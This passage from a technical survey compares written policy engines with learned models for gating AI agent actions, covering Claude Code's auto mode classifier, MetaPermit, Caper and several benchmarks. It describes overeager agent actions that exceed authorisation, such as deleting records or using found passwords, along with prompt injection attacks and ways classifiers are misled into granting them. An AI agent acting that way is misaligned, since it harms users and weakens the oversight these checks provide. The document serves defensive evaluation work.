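The combined system matched 85.1% of the answers, with a false grant rate of 15.2% and a false denial rate of 14.8%. On the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, it matched 94.4%. Always sharing would have matched 69%, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers were grants. Without the person's earlier decisions, the system matched only 66.9%, slightly worse than always sharing. Adding the person's answers about one to four earlier tasks raised this to 77.7%.

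Predicting people's choices would be harder in real use, because the test left out the "once" answers, which were more than half of the total. People who answer "once" want the assistant to ask again, and they are probably the least certain of what they want. Even a correct prediction can lead to a bad decision, because people often share too much. About 97% of participants shared at least one item that the task didn't need, and a system that learns from them will do the same.

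### Approval fatigue

Mistaken approvals can do more harm with coding agents, since one wrong command can delete a database. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running most commands. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The high approval rate may only reflect that most commands are safe, but the rejected plans show that users push back when they are paying attention. Many seem to approve individual commands without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue.

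Users can avoid the prompts by writing allow-rules, a small explicit policy of their own. Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands by June 2026. It also reported that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that run whatever code they receive. A Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere, so a rule that allows every Python command lets the agent do almost anything.

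It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Even if they cover only users with rules, about a quarter of all users had a rule this broad. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips the prompts completely. Explicit policies can be precise, but people have little reason to make them precise when they write them to avoid interruptions.

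### How auto mode decides

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a language model takes over most of the user's approvals. The agent's proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. A deny-rule blocks an action in every mode. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, and so do actions that match one of the user's narrow allow-rules. Auto mode ignores the very broad allow-rules.
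2. Edits to most files inside the project folder go ahead without a check, because the user can review them and undo them later.
3. Other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. A fast filter answers with a single yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter blocks an action, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and can reverse the block.
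5. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier's instructions include more than twenty rules in English about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or switching off logs. Organisations can add their own rules and list the servers they trust. These written rules resemble an explicit policy, but the classifier is a learned model that takes them as part of its input, and no fixed procedure derives its decision from them. Only the deny-rules and allow-rules in the first step are explicit policy in the strict sense.

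Anthropic also limits the classifier's input to the user's messages and the agent's actions. It excludes the agent's explanations because an agent that has gone wrong might argue convincingly that the user had already approved a deletion. It excludes the results of the agent's actions because they can contain web pages and files written by strangers. Leaving both out is the same defence as withholding an attribute that users can fake.

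Anthropic tested other combinations before choosing this one. Adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching dangerous actions. When the classifier saw only the actions, it made the fewest false grants but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The chosen design still loses some useful information. For example, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

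### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic published these results when it introduced auto mode:

| Test actions | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | false denials | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | false grants | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | false grants | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager if it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as using a password the agent happened to find. The classifier has two stages, a filter and a slower check, and blocks an action only if both flag it. Adding the slower stage can therefore only reduce false denials and increase false grants. That stage cleared about 95% of the safe actions that the filter had wrongly stopped, but it also released about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter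 had caught.

The 17% figure is the most important and the least certain. If it means 9 of 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

### Treating loosely related consent as permission

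Anthropic examined the false grants and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes). The agent overwrote the code's shared history, and the classifier treated the request as consent. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

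The difficulty is that users usually state a goal, while an access request specifies an action and a resource. Suppose the payroll firm's head of finance tells an agent to "tidy up the payroll folder", and the agent requests permission to delete last year's records. The firm's two written rules don't cover deletion, so a policy engine denies the request. The classifier has to determine whether "tidy up" includes deleting records, which a careful colleague might ask about before deciding.

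Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 prompts they wrote for common system-administration jobs in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation. One reason is that 36.8% of all the actions were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier.

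The classifier also did badly on the other 160 actions. It allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and 68.1% of the authorised ones, so its decisions here were almost unrelated to whether an action was authorised. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately chose difficult cases, which are less common in ordinary work. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since their test in April.

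The classifier relies heavily on explicit consent. *Ajar* (2026), which compares several defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every tested action when the instruction for it was in the user's own message.

### People compared with the classifier

A false grant rate of 17% would be poor for a careful reviewer, but Anthropic's case for auto mode depends on how careful real reviewers are. Anthropic published an experiment on this in August 2026. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run.

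| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The share that the testers stopped also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

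Anthropic was testing its own product, and the conditions probably made the testers look worse than real users. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed a file. The commands were clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the classifier than the overeager actions in the March test. Anthropic gives no false denial rate for this experiment. The result is good evidence that a classifier does better than people who click through prompts, but weaker evidence that it does better than an engineer who knows they are changing a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to such systems.

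Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for was also less common in auto mode, occurring in 2.4% of sessions, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People can do much better when prompts are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third group wrote standing rules to allow, refuse or ask about each of four kinds of action.

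The group with standing rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, about 40% based on Yan's counts, compared with about 60% for people who approved every action and 54% for the model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, a person approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

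The 60% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Deciding whether an assistant should send an email takes less expertise than reading a shell command, and 18 prompts are too few to form a habit. Together, the studies suggest that asking people is a reasonable safeguard for a few important actions but a poor one for hundreds of routine ones.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode whatever the plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which describes the software as of 12 November, lists exceptions that still start with manual approval, including automated runs without a user present and a configuration for medical data. Administrators can choose another default or switch auto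 mode off.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, hoping the agent will follow them. An injected instruction is like a forged attribute, except that it can be any text anywhere in that material, whereas an attribute has a fixed place and a limited set of values. Groschupp and colleagues left such attacks out of their phone study, although an app's developer could easily write a description intended to influence the model.

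Auto mode has two defences against deceptive text. A separate detector scans everything the agent reads and adds a warning to suspicious text. If the text deceives the agent anyway, the classifier still checks the resulting action, without being shown that text. It can therefore flag an action such as sending passwords to an unknown website, whatever reason the text gave for it.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test these defences with 72 attack scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with Codex's own automatic reviewer.

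The test provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because nearly every attack on the Claude models failed without it. With all permission checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. The attackers had also developed their methods against an older Claude model, so someone who can practise on the current one might do better. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of AI systems, would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation.

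Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the share of these attacks it wrongly allowed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement came from giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public, because an upload that is routine for a private repository can be a leak if the repository is public.

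### Commands with hidden effects

A command's text often doesn't show what it will do. Developers use "make clean", for example, to delete temporary files, but a file in the project defines what it deletes, so in some projects it may remove the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 dangerous tasks around this problem. Each is paired with a safe task that has the same request and command and differs only in the code that the command runs.

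A classifier that receives only the request and the command can't tell the twins apart because its inputs are identical for both, just as an engine can't distinguish employees with identical attributes. The researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the results reflect its design more than the product customers use. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and in 71.6% when nothing checked the agent's commands.

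On a separate set of 682 tasks, where the harm was not always hidden, auto mode reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 14.8%, but the share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%. The comparison isn't exact, because the unchecked agent ran in a different program.

Wu, Chen and colleagues propose running each command before deciding whether to allow it. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, disconnects the workspace from the network, runs the command and records which files it read or changed. A language model then compares this record with what the user asked for. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and restores the snapshot otherwise.

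| Information for the same approving model | Harm in dangerous tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the record, the model could avoid harm only by also blocking most safe commands. Asking it to predict the effects reduced harm further, but it wrongly denied just as many commands because the predictions didn't resolve its uncertainty. It could tell the twins apart only from observed effects. Running commands first added about half a second to each approved command.

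The method depends on being able to undo a program's actions. Caper can restore a deleted file but can't recall a sent email, so it cuts off the network. A program could also behave well in the trial and badly later, and the researchers didn't test attackers who try this.

### Testing models against policy engines

Most of these studies have to rely on someone's opinion of the correct decision, but a policy engine supplies an exact standard. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, used policy engines to build part of AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark published in October. They collected public example policies for Cedar and OpenFGA and ran 1,215 test requests through the engines, which allowed 767 and denied 448. Each language model then received the policy, the request and the relevant facts, and had to reach the same decision as the engine.

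| Engine | False grants, out of 448 | Proper requests granted, out of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar or OpenFGA | 0 | 767 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 648 |

Qwen3.5-27B, an open model of moderate size, was right on 99.1% of requests. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved more than half of the forbidden requests. When Safeguard, an OpenAI model for applying written safety policies, made a mistake, it was usually refusing a request it should have approved.

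Qwen3.5-27B's only false grant let Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it, although owning a document gives no rights over the folder. Safeguard wrongly stopped Diana from viewing an expense claim she had submitted. Under the policy, a submitter is an editor and an editor is a viewer, but the model did not follow this chain, which OpenFGA does routinely.

Requiring a second reviewer's approval can prevent false grants but cannot correct false denials. Adding Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removed the only false grant but also rejected 171 proper requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. On this mix of requests, adding Safeguard is worthwhile only if a false grant does more than 171 times as much harm as a false denial. Adding Qwen3.5-9B instead did not remove the false grant and rejected 109 proper requests.

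A second part of the benchmark has no formal policy and instead describes 50 situations in ordinary language. Each has four versions in which the action stays the same and only the permission changes. For example, a refund might be allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. Three security experts supplied the answers, and all three agreed on 186 of the 200 versions. Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard both got all 160 test cases right. Qwen3Guard, which screens text for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, so a model that recognises dangerous content may be useless for deciding who has permission.

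Jing and colleagues also found that a bad engine can look secure. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed structured answer, at least 117 of its 160 responses had the wrong format and contained no usable decision. The system blocked all of those actions, so it made very few false grants, but it also blocked most of the legitimate requests. An evaluation that counted only blocked attacks would have missed this problem. Forcing the output into the right format fixed it.

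A policy engine is still a better choice than a language model despite the 99.1% score, because two such engines, Cedar and OpenFGA, defined the correct answers and a model could at best equal them. At the same error rates, a model deciding a million requests would produce about 820 false grants and 8,200 false denials. The engine would make none of these errors. Replacing it would leave the firm unable to prove what the policy can never allow, and each decision would take longer. The benchmark also favors the models. Its policies are public, so some may have been in the training data, and each prompt already contained the facts the model needed, which a working engine has to look up.

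A policy engine can enforce only rules that someone has expressed formally, and many of the rules developers care about don't fit that form. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in plain English for Claude Code. An automatic count found a matching built-in control for only 16.6% of them, and when people checked a sample, about two-thirds of the supposed matches were wrong. A permission rule can block a particular command or folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that requires reading the file and judging whether a string of characters is a password.

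## Combining a learned model with written rules

Enforcing "never commit secrets" takes both a judgment and a rule. A model can judge whether a string of characters looks like a password, and a written rule can then block any commit containing a string the model flags. There are four main ways to combine models and rules, and they differ in what a firm can still prove about its decisions.

| Arrangement | What enters | What decides a request | What a firm can prove |
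|---|---|---|---|
| A model proposes rules and a person approves them | existing rules or logs | the approved rules | any property of those rules |
| A model supplies a score or attribute to a written rule | facts about the request and the model's output | the rule | how the rule treats each possible output, but not that the output is right |
| Rules set limits and a model decides within them | attributes of the request | the rules outside the limits, the model inside | that the engine never grants anything outside the limits |
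| Rules decide what they cover and a model decides the rest | attributes of the request | whichever of the two is responsible | properties of the covered requests only |

### Proposals that a person approves

*PAMMELA* (Gumma, Mitra and colleagues) uses a classifier to extend a policy when an organisation changes. If a university opens an information technology department, for example, the classifier trains on the existing rules for other departments, along with denials for the combinations that no rule allows. It then grants or denies requests from the new department, and PAMMELA turns each decision into a candidate rule. One rule lets first-year students in information technology open their department's first-year assignments. An administrator decides which rules to add.

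The researchers tested six classifiers on three datasets they had made by hand. The error counts below follow from the precision and recall they report for the most accurate classifier on each:

| Dataset | Best classifier | Accuracy | False grants | False denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple university | extra trees, a relative of the random forest | 88.4% | 16 of 412 | 101 of 598 |
| Detailed university | neural network | 89.0% | 14 of 175 | 39 of 308 |
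| Software company | decision tree | 88.2% | 11 of 192 | 23 of 95 |

Gumma and colleagues expect administrators to save time because they need to correct only the wrong answers. But administrators don't know in advance which answers are wrong, so they would have to read all 513 proposed grants in the first dataset to find the 16 false ones. A firm also wouldn't know which classifier to use, because the neural network that did best on the detailed university was right only 73% of the time on the simple one.

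Some cloud providers offer permission recommenders, which apply the same arrangement to removals. They might recommend deleting a permission that nobody has used for 90 days. If one recommended in June that the payroll firm delete its year-end rule for external accountants, the head of finance could refuse.

Of the ways to combine a learned model with written rules, having the model propose rules for a person to approve sacrifices the least. The policy engine holds only ordinary rules, so the firm can check them with a solver before they take effect. The weak point is the approval, because a person who accepts hundreds of proposals without reading them adds little protection.

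### Scores and thresholds

In risk-based sign-in, a model estimates how unusual a login is from facts such as the device and location. A written rule then requires a second proof of identity if the score is too high. Anyone can read the rule, but how well it works depends on the accuracy of the score.

The military engine that Roy and colleagues built shows how a sensible-looking formula can go wrong. Its language-model checkers for identity, certificates and threats can each veto a request. If none does, the engine averages the trust scores *s* from all the checkers it has consulted, weighted by each checker's stated confidence *c*:

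T = Σ(c × s) ÷ Σc

It grants the request if T reaches a threshold, such as 0.70 in a low-sensitivity zone or 0.85 in a high-sensitivity one. In the researchers' example, four checkers each give a score of 1, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95, so T is 1.

The last of these checks whether the request complies with the data-access policy, but it cannot veto a request. If it had found a clear violation and given a score of 0 with the same confidence, T would have been 2.35 ÷ 3.30, or 0.71, and the engine would still have granted the request in a low-sensitivity zone. An auditor can find this flaw with simple arithmetic because the final step is a fixed formula, but the scores are much harder to check.

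### How MetaPermit decides

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) has a language model describe each action an AI agent proposes and leaves the decision to a fixed policy. In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note from an attacker, Eve, telling it to send the money to Eve instead. A rule that allows transfers would allow both payments unless it listed every legitimate recipient.

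Before each use of a tool, the model receives the user's request, a description of the tool, the proposed inputs and the results of earlier steps. It answers five questions by choosing from fixed lists:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | yes, no |
| Is the goal clear? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data? | high risk, low risk |
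| Does the tool serve the goal? | directly, as a prerequisite, as optional support, not at all |
| Does the user's request justify the inputs? | yes, no |

A policy engine then applies the first of these rules that matches:

1. Deny if the user doesn't want an action.
2. Deny if the goal is incomprehensible.
3. Deny if the tool doesn't serve the goal.
4. Deny if the request doesn't justify the inputs.
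5. Deny if the goal is ambiguous and the risk is high.
6. Deny if the risk is high and the tool is only optional support.
7. Allow if the risk is low.
8. Allow if the goal is clear and the tool serves it directly or as a prerequisite.
9. Deny everything else.

Rule 4 blocks the transfer to Eve because nothing in Alice's request justifies that recipient. The engine returns this reason to the agent, which can try again with Bob's account, as Rule 8 allows. In a test on 70 cases, agents completed 60% of tasks when they received such reasons and 50% when the engine blocked actions without giving a reason.

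The five questions have 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 combinations of answers, and only eight of them lead to a grant. An administrator could check the whole policy in an afternoon and prove, for example, that it never grants an action whose inputs the model has marked as unjustified. The last rule also guarantees a denial if an answer is incomplete or garbled.

None of this guarantees that the model's answers are right, a limit Ma and colleagues acknowledge. If the model mistakenly marks Eve's account as justified, the policy works exactly as written and Rule 8 grants the transfer. A reviewer can at least find the wrong answer in the log, which wouldn't be possible if the model had returned only "allow".

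### MetaPermit's results

The researchers ran 7,545 attack cases from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks in which agents do tasks such as banking and shopping while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. They compared MetaPermit with two other defences. CaMeL separates planning from the handling of untrusted data, and IPIGuard fixes a graph of permitted tool calls before the agent reads any outside data.

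| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen3-235B | Tasks completed, Qwen3-235B | Attacks that succeeded, MiniMax-M2.7 | Tasks completed, MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 62.4% | 2.9% | 62.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.5% | 42.2% | 0.3% | 25.8% |
| IPIGuard | 3.1% | 42.0% | 0.9% | 30.3% |
| MetaPermit | 0% | 50.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |

In all six cases that make up the 0.1%, the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, and the agent took no harmful action. On a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, MetaPermit reduced successful attacks from 9.0% to 1.5%.

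MetaPermit clearly beat the other defences on average, but it sharply reduced the completion of open-ended tasks. With Qwen3-235B, the share of software-project tasks completed fell from 69% without a defence to 19% with MetaPermit, and the share of shopping tasks completed fell from 45% to 9%. False denials probably explain much of the drop. CaMeL completed none of these tasks, so the problem isn't unique to MetaPermit.

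Ma and colleagues also asked the same models to allow or deny each action directly, without the five questions. On a sample of cases, Qwen3-235B completed fewer tasks this way than under MetaPermit (12.8% compared with 29.3%), and slightly more attacks succeeded. The wording of the instructions may account for part of the gap. The researchers describe the output format as the only difference, but their printed instructions for the direct version are much shorter and lack MetaPermit's warning about planted instructions.

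The fixed policy made decisions only somewhat more consistent. The researchers submitted 50 requests 20 times each. All five answers stayed the same across runs for only three requests. Because different answers can lead to the same decision, the final decision stayed the same for 21 requests, compared with 16 when the model decided directly. Ma and colleagues correctly describe this as 31% more consistent, but MetaPermit's decisions still varied for the other 29 requests. An ordinary policy engine working from recorded attributes would have made the same decision each time a request was repeated.

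In the hardest test, the model received 95 malicious actions along with text that revealed the policy and included instructions on which answers to give. MetaPermit granted none of the actions, although the text changed the model's risk answer from high to low in about 17% of cases. With a sample of 95, the true rate of granting such actions could still be as high as about 3%.

In the same test, the first two answers changed in 2.1% and 1.1% of cases, although Ma and colleagues say planted text can't affect them because they depend only on the user's request. The tested software departs from that design by asking all five questions at once and including the results of earlier steps. Asking the first two questions separately, with only the user's request as input, would make the software match the design.

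### Policies written for each task

Other systems have a language model write a new policy for each task. Ma and colleagues describe two of them, Conseca and Progent. Conseca writes the policy from trusted information before the agent starts, and an agent using it completed 60% of 20 Linux tasks. Progent can also tighten the policy during the task, using a solver to check the changes, but must ask the user before loosening it. It reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

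A policy for one task can be precise. If Alice gives Bob's account number, the policy can allow a transfer to that account and no other, and the engine only has to compare two numbers. A planted note can't change the result if the model wrote the policy before reading anything untrusted. In MetaPermit, by contrast, the model judges each action anew, with the planted note in its context.

If Alice asks for "a refund to Bob" without giving his account number, the number may appear only in the transactions. A policy written in advance can't include that number, so it must either allow transfers too broadly or block the refund until someone extends the policy. MetaPermit can handle this case because it reads the transactions first.

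The two designs also need different audits. An administrator can approve MetaPermit's nine rules once, but if a model writes a policy for each task, a firm whose agents do 1,000 tasks a day would have 1,000 new policies to review daily. A solver can prove what each policy allows, but it can't prove that the model understood the task. The model may also write different policies for two nearly identical requests.

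### Rules as outer limits

In the third arrangement, a model chooses what to do but can't go beyond limits that people have set. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) lets users give an agent permissions, such as reading the calendar for October 2026. When the agent attempts an action, the application works out which permissions it needs. AC4A subtracts those the user has granted and allows the action only if none remain.

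Suppose a user asks an agent to find room for a meeting, and the agent tries to delete other events to make room. If the agent has permission to read the calendar and create events but not to change existing ones, AC4A blocks the deletion. AC4A would not stop the agent from creating the meeting on the wrong day. Sharma and Grossman explain that access control keeps an agent's actions within its permissions but can't make them correct.

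AC4A's limits list what the agent may do, so anything the user forgets to mention stays forbidden. A firm could instead list what is prohibited and let a model decide everything else. The engine then never grants a prohibited request, as long as it receives accurate attributes, but the list doesn't reduce false grants among the other requests.

A correct list of prohibitions may also miss many forbidden requests. For each of two policies, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati took four candidate lists and removed every prohibition that would have blocked a legitimate request. The remaining prohibitions covered at most 3% of the forbidden requests in the document-handling policy and between 15% and 50% in the workforce policy, so the model would have had to catch the rest.

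Of the 113 prohibitions that language models wrote, 12 blocked nothing. One of the 12 restricted "registered private receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered. A firm should therefore check that each prohibition blocks at least one request and no legitimate ones.

### Rules for some requests and a model for the rest

Polisma is a system that learns access rules from past decisions. Abu Jabal, Bertino and colleagues (2020), in *FLAP*, summarise how it works:

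1. It finds associations between users and resources in past decisions and turns them into rules.
2. It generalises the rules, using statistics and sources such as organisation charts.
3. It adds restrictions where a generalised rule might allow too much.
4. It applies a classifier to past decisions that the rules don't cover, and turns the results into more rules.

Polisma uses its classifier while building the policy, and the finished engine contains only rules. An administrator can read and verify all of them, including those that came from the classifier.

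A firm could instead keep the model running and send it every request that the rules don't cover. Most policies, however, cover every request. The payroll firm's engine, for example, denies whatever its two rules don't allow, so the model would have nothing to decide. To use both, the firm would need rules that grant some requests, rules that deny others, and a provision that sends the rest to the model.

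Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati know of no mining algorithm that produces such a set. They tried building one by keeping the candidate rules that matched the most records. On all four policies they tested, this produced only deny rules, because forbidden requests far outnumber permitted ones. They solved the problem by alternately picking grant and deny rules.

Whether the split improves decisions depends on which is better at the requests the rules cover:

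change in error rate = share of requests covered × (rules' error rate − model's error rate on those requests)

The calculation needs to be done separately for false grants and false denials. On the document-handling policy, with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong, the error rates on covered requests were:

| Rules kept | False denials, rules | False denials, model | False grants, rules | False grants, model |
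|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those matching the most records | 100% | 5.8% | 0% | 30.3% |
| Alternating grants and denials | 1.1% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 24.0% |

Comparing only false grants would favor the first set, which denies everybody. The alternating set had lower rates of both false grants and false denials than the model. It covered about 74% of the proper requests and 12% of the improper ones, so using it would cut the overall false denial rate by about 2.5 percentage points and the false grant rate by about 1.4.

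That gain is modest and did not hold in every test. When the training labels were all correct, the rules made slightly more false grants than the model. The alternating set also did not beat the model on both measures for the workforce policy. This arrangement is therefore better suited to a firm that needs proofs about the covered requests than to one that mainly wants fewer errors.

### How errors combine

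When rules and a model both decide the same request, the firm has to choose whether a grant needs both or just one of them. If both must allow a request, an improper one gets through only when both are wrong. The false grant rate therefore can't exceed the smaller of their two rates. A proper request fails if either denies it, so the false denial rate can be as high as the sum of the two:

- false grant rate ≤ min(rules' false grant rate, model's false grant rate)
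- false denial rate ≤ rules' false denial rate + model's false denial rate

If either may allow a request, the limits swap. The false grant rate can then be as high as the sum, and the false denial rate can't exceed the smaller of the two. With rates of 5% each, the results are:

| Overlap between their errors | Both must allow: false grants | Both must allow: false denials | Either may allow: false grants | Either may allow: false denials |
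|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25% | 9.75% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Always on the same requests | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Never on the same requests | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The drop from 5% to 0.25% requires the two deciders to make mistakes independently, which is a strong assumption. A second decider helps most when it has different information from the first. A model trained on a policy engine's log will learn that engine's mistakes. If the payroll firm never meant contractors to write, a model trained on grants under Rule 2 will probably let Dana write too.

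A second decider isn't worthwhile for every firm, even if its errors are independent of the first's. The engine described earlier makes 5 false grants and 495 false denials in 10,000 requests, of which 1% are improper. If a second decider with the same error rates must also approve each request, the expected number of false grants falls to 0.25, but false denials rise to about 965. The firm gains only if a false grant is more than 99 times as harmful as a false denial. Jing and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added Safeguard as a second reviewer.

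These formulas apply to an engine with outer limits, where both the rules and the model must approve an action. They don't apply to MetaPermit, because the only information its rules use about an action is the model's five answers. If a wrong answer satisfies an "allow" rule, there is no second check.

### When rules and model disagree

Policy languages have standard ways to settle conflicts between rules. "Deny overrides" refuses a request if any rule denies it, and "permit overrides" allows a request if any rule permits it. Abu Jabal and colleagues warn that always favouring one side can leave people with too much or too little access. When two rules conflict, their method keeps each rule's decision for requests that only that rule covers. For requests that both rules cover, it uses the decision that agrees with more past examples.

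A firm can't split a neural network in this way, so it needs a general policy for disagreements. Nobi and colleagues suggest letting the written rules override the network and then training the network on the result. This preserves the rules' guarantees, but it would gradually train the network to agree with the rules even where they are wrong. In Dana's case, Rule 2 allows her to write, while the regression with a threshold of 0.5 denies access. That disagreement may be the firm's only sign that the rule is too broad, and training the model to match Rule 2 would remove it. It would be safer to have someone investigate disagreements first and to train only on decisions that a person has confirmed.

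Nobi and colleagues also propose running a neural network in the background for monitoring or auditing. The rules would decide every request, and the model would flag decisions that look wrong. A mistaken flag takes some staff time but doesn't stop anyone from working. But if the rules wrongly grant access, the grant takes effect at once and lasts until somebody reviews it.

Reviewing every disagreement between the rules and the model can take many hours. If each makes independent errors on 5% of requests, they will disagree on 9.5% of them (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). For 10,000 requests, that means 950 reviews, which would take nearly 16 hours at a minute each. About 25 other errors would go unflagged because the rules and the model would agree on the wrong decision. A firm would probably review only the grants to sensitive resources, or only the cases where the model is most confident that the rules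 are wrong.

### The cost of keeping both

A firm that uses both a learned model and written rules has to maintain the rules, retrain the model and check the effects of every change to either. How the firm combines them also determines which changes are easy. If both must allow access, an administrator can revoke an employee's access at once by editing a rule, but a new employee whom the rules allow may have to wait until the model learns to allow them too. If it is enough for either to allow access, new access is easy to grant, but revoking it requires both to deny it.

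Using a language model also slows decisions. MetaPermit normally adds a model call before every action an agent takes, and such calls made Roy and colleagues' engine far slower than written rules. When both the model and the rules must allow a request, checking the rules first and calling the model only if they allow it can save much of this time.
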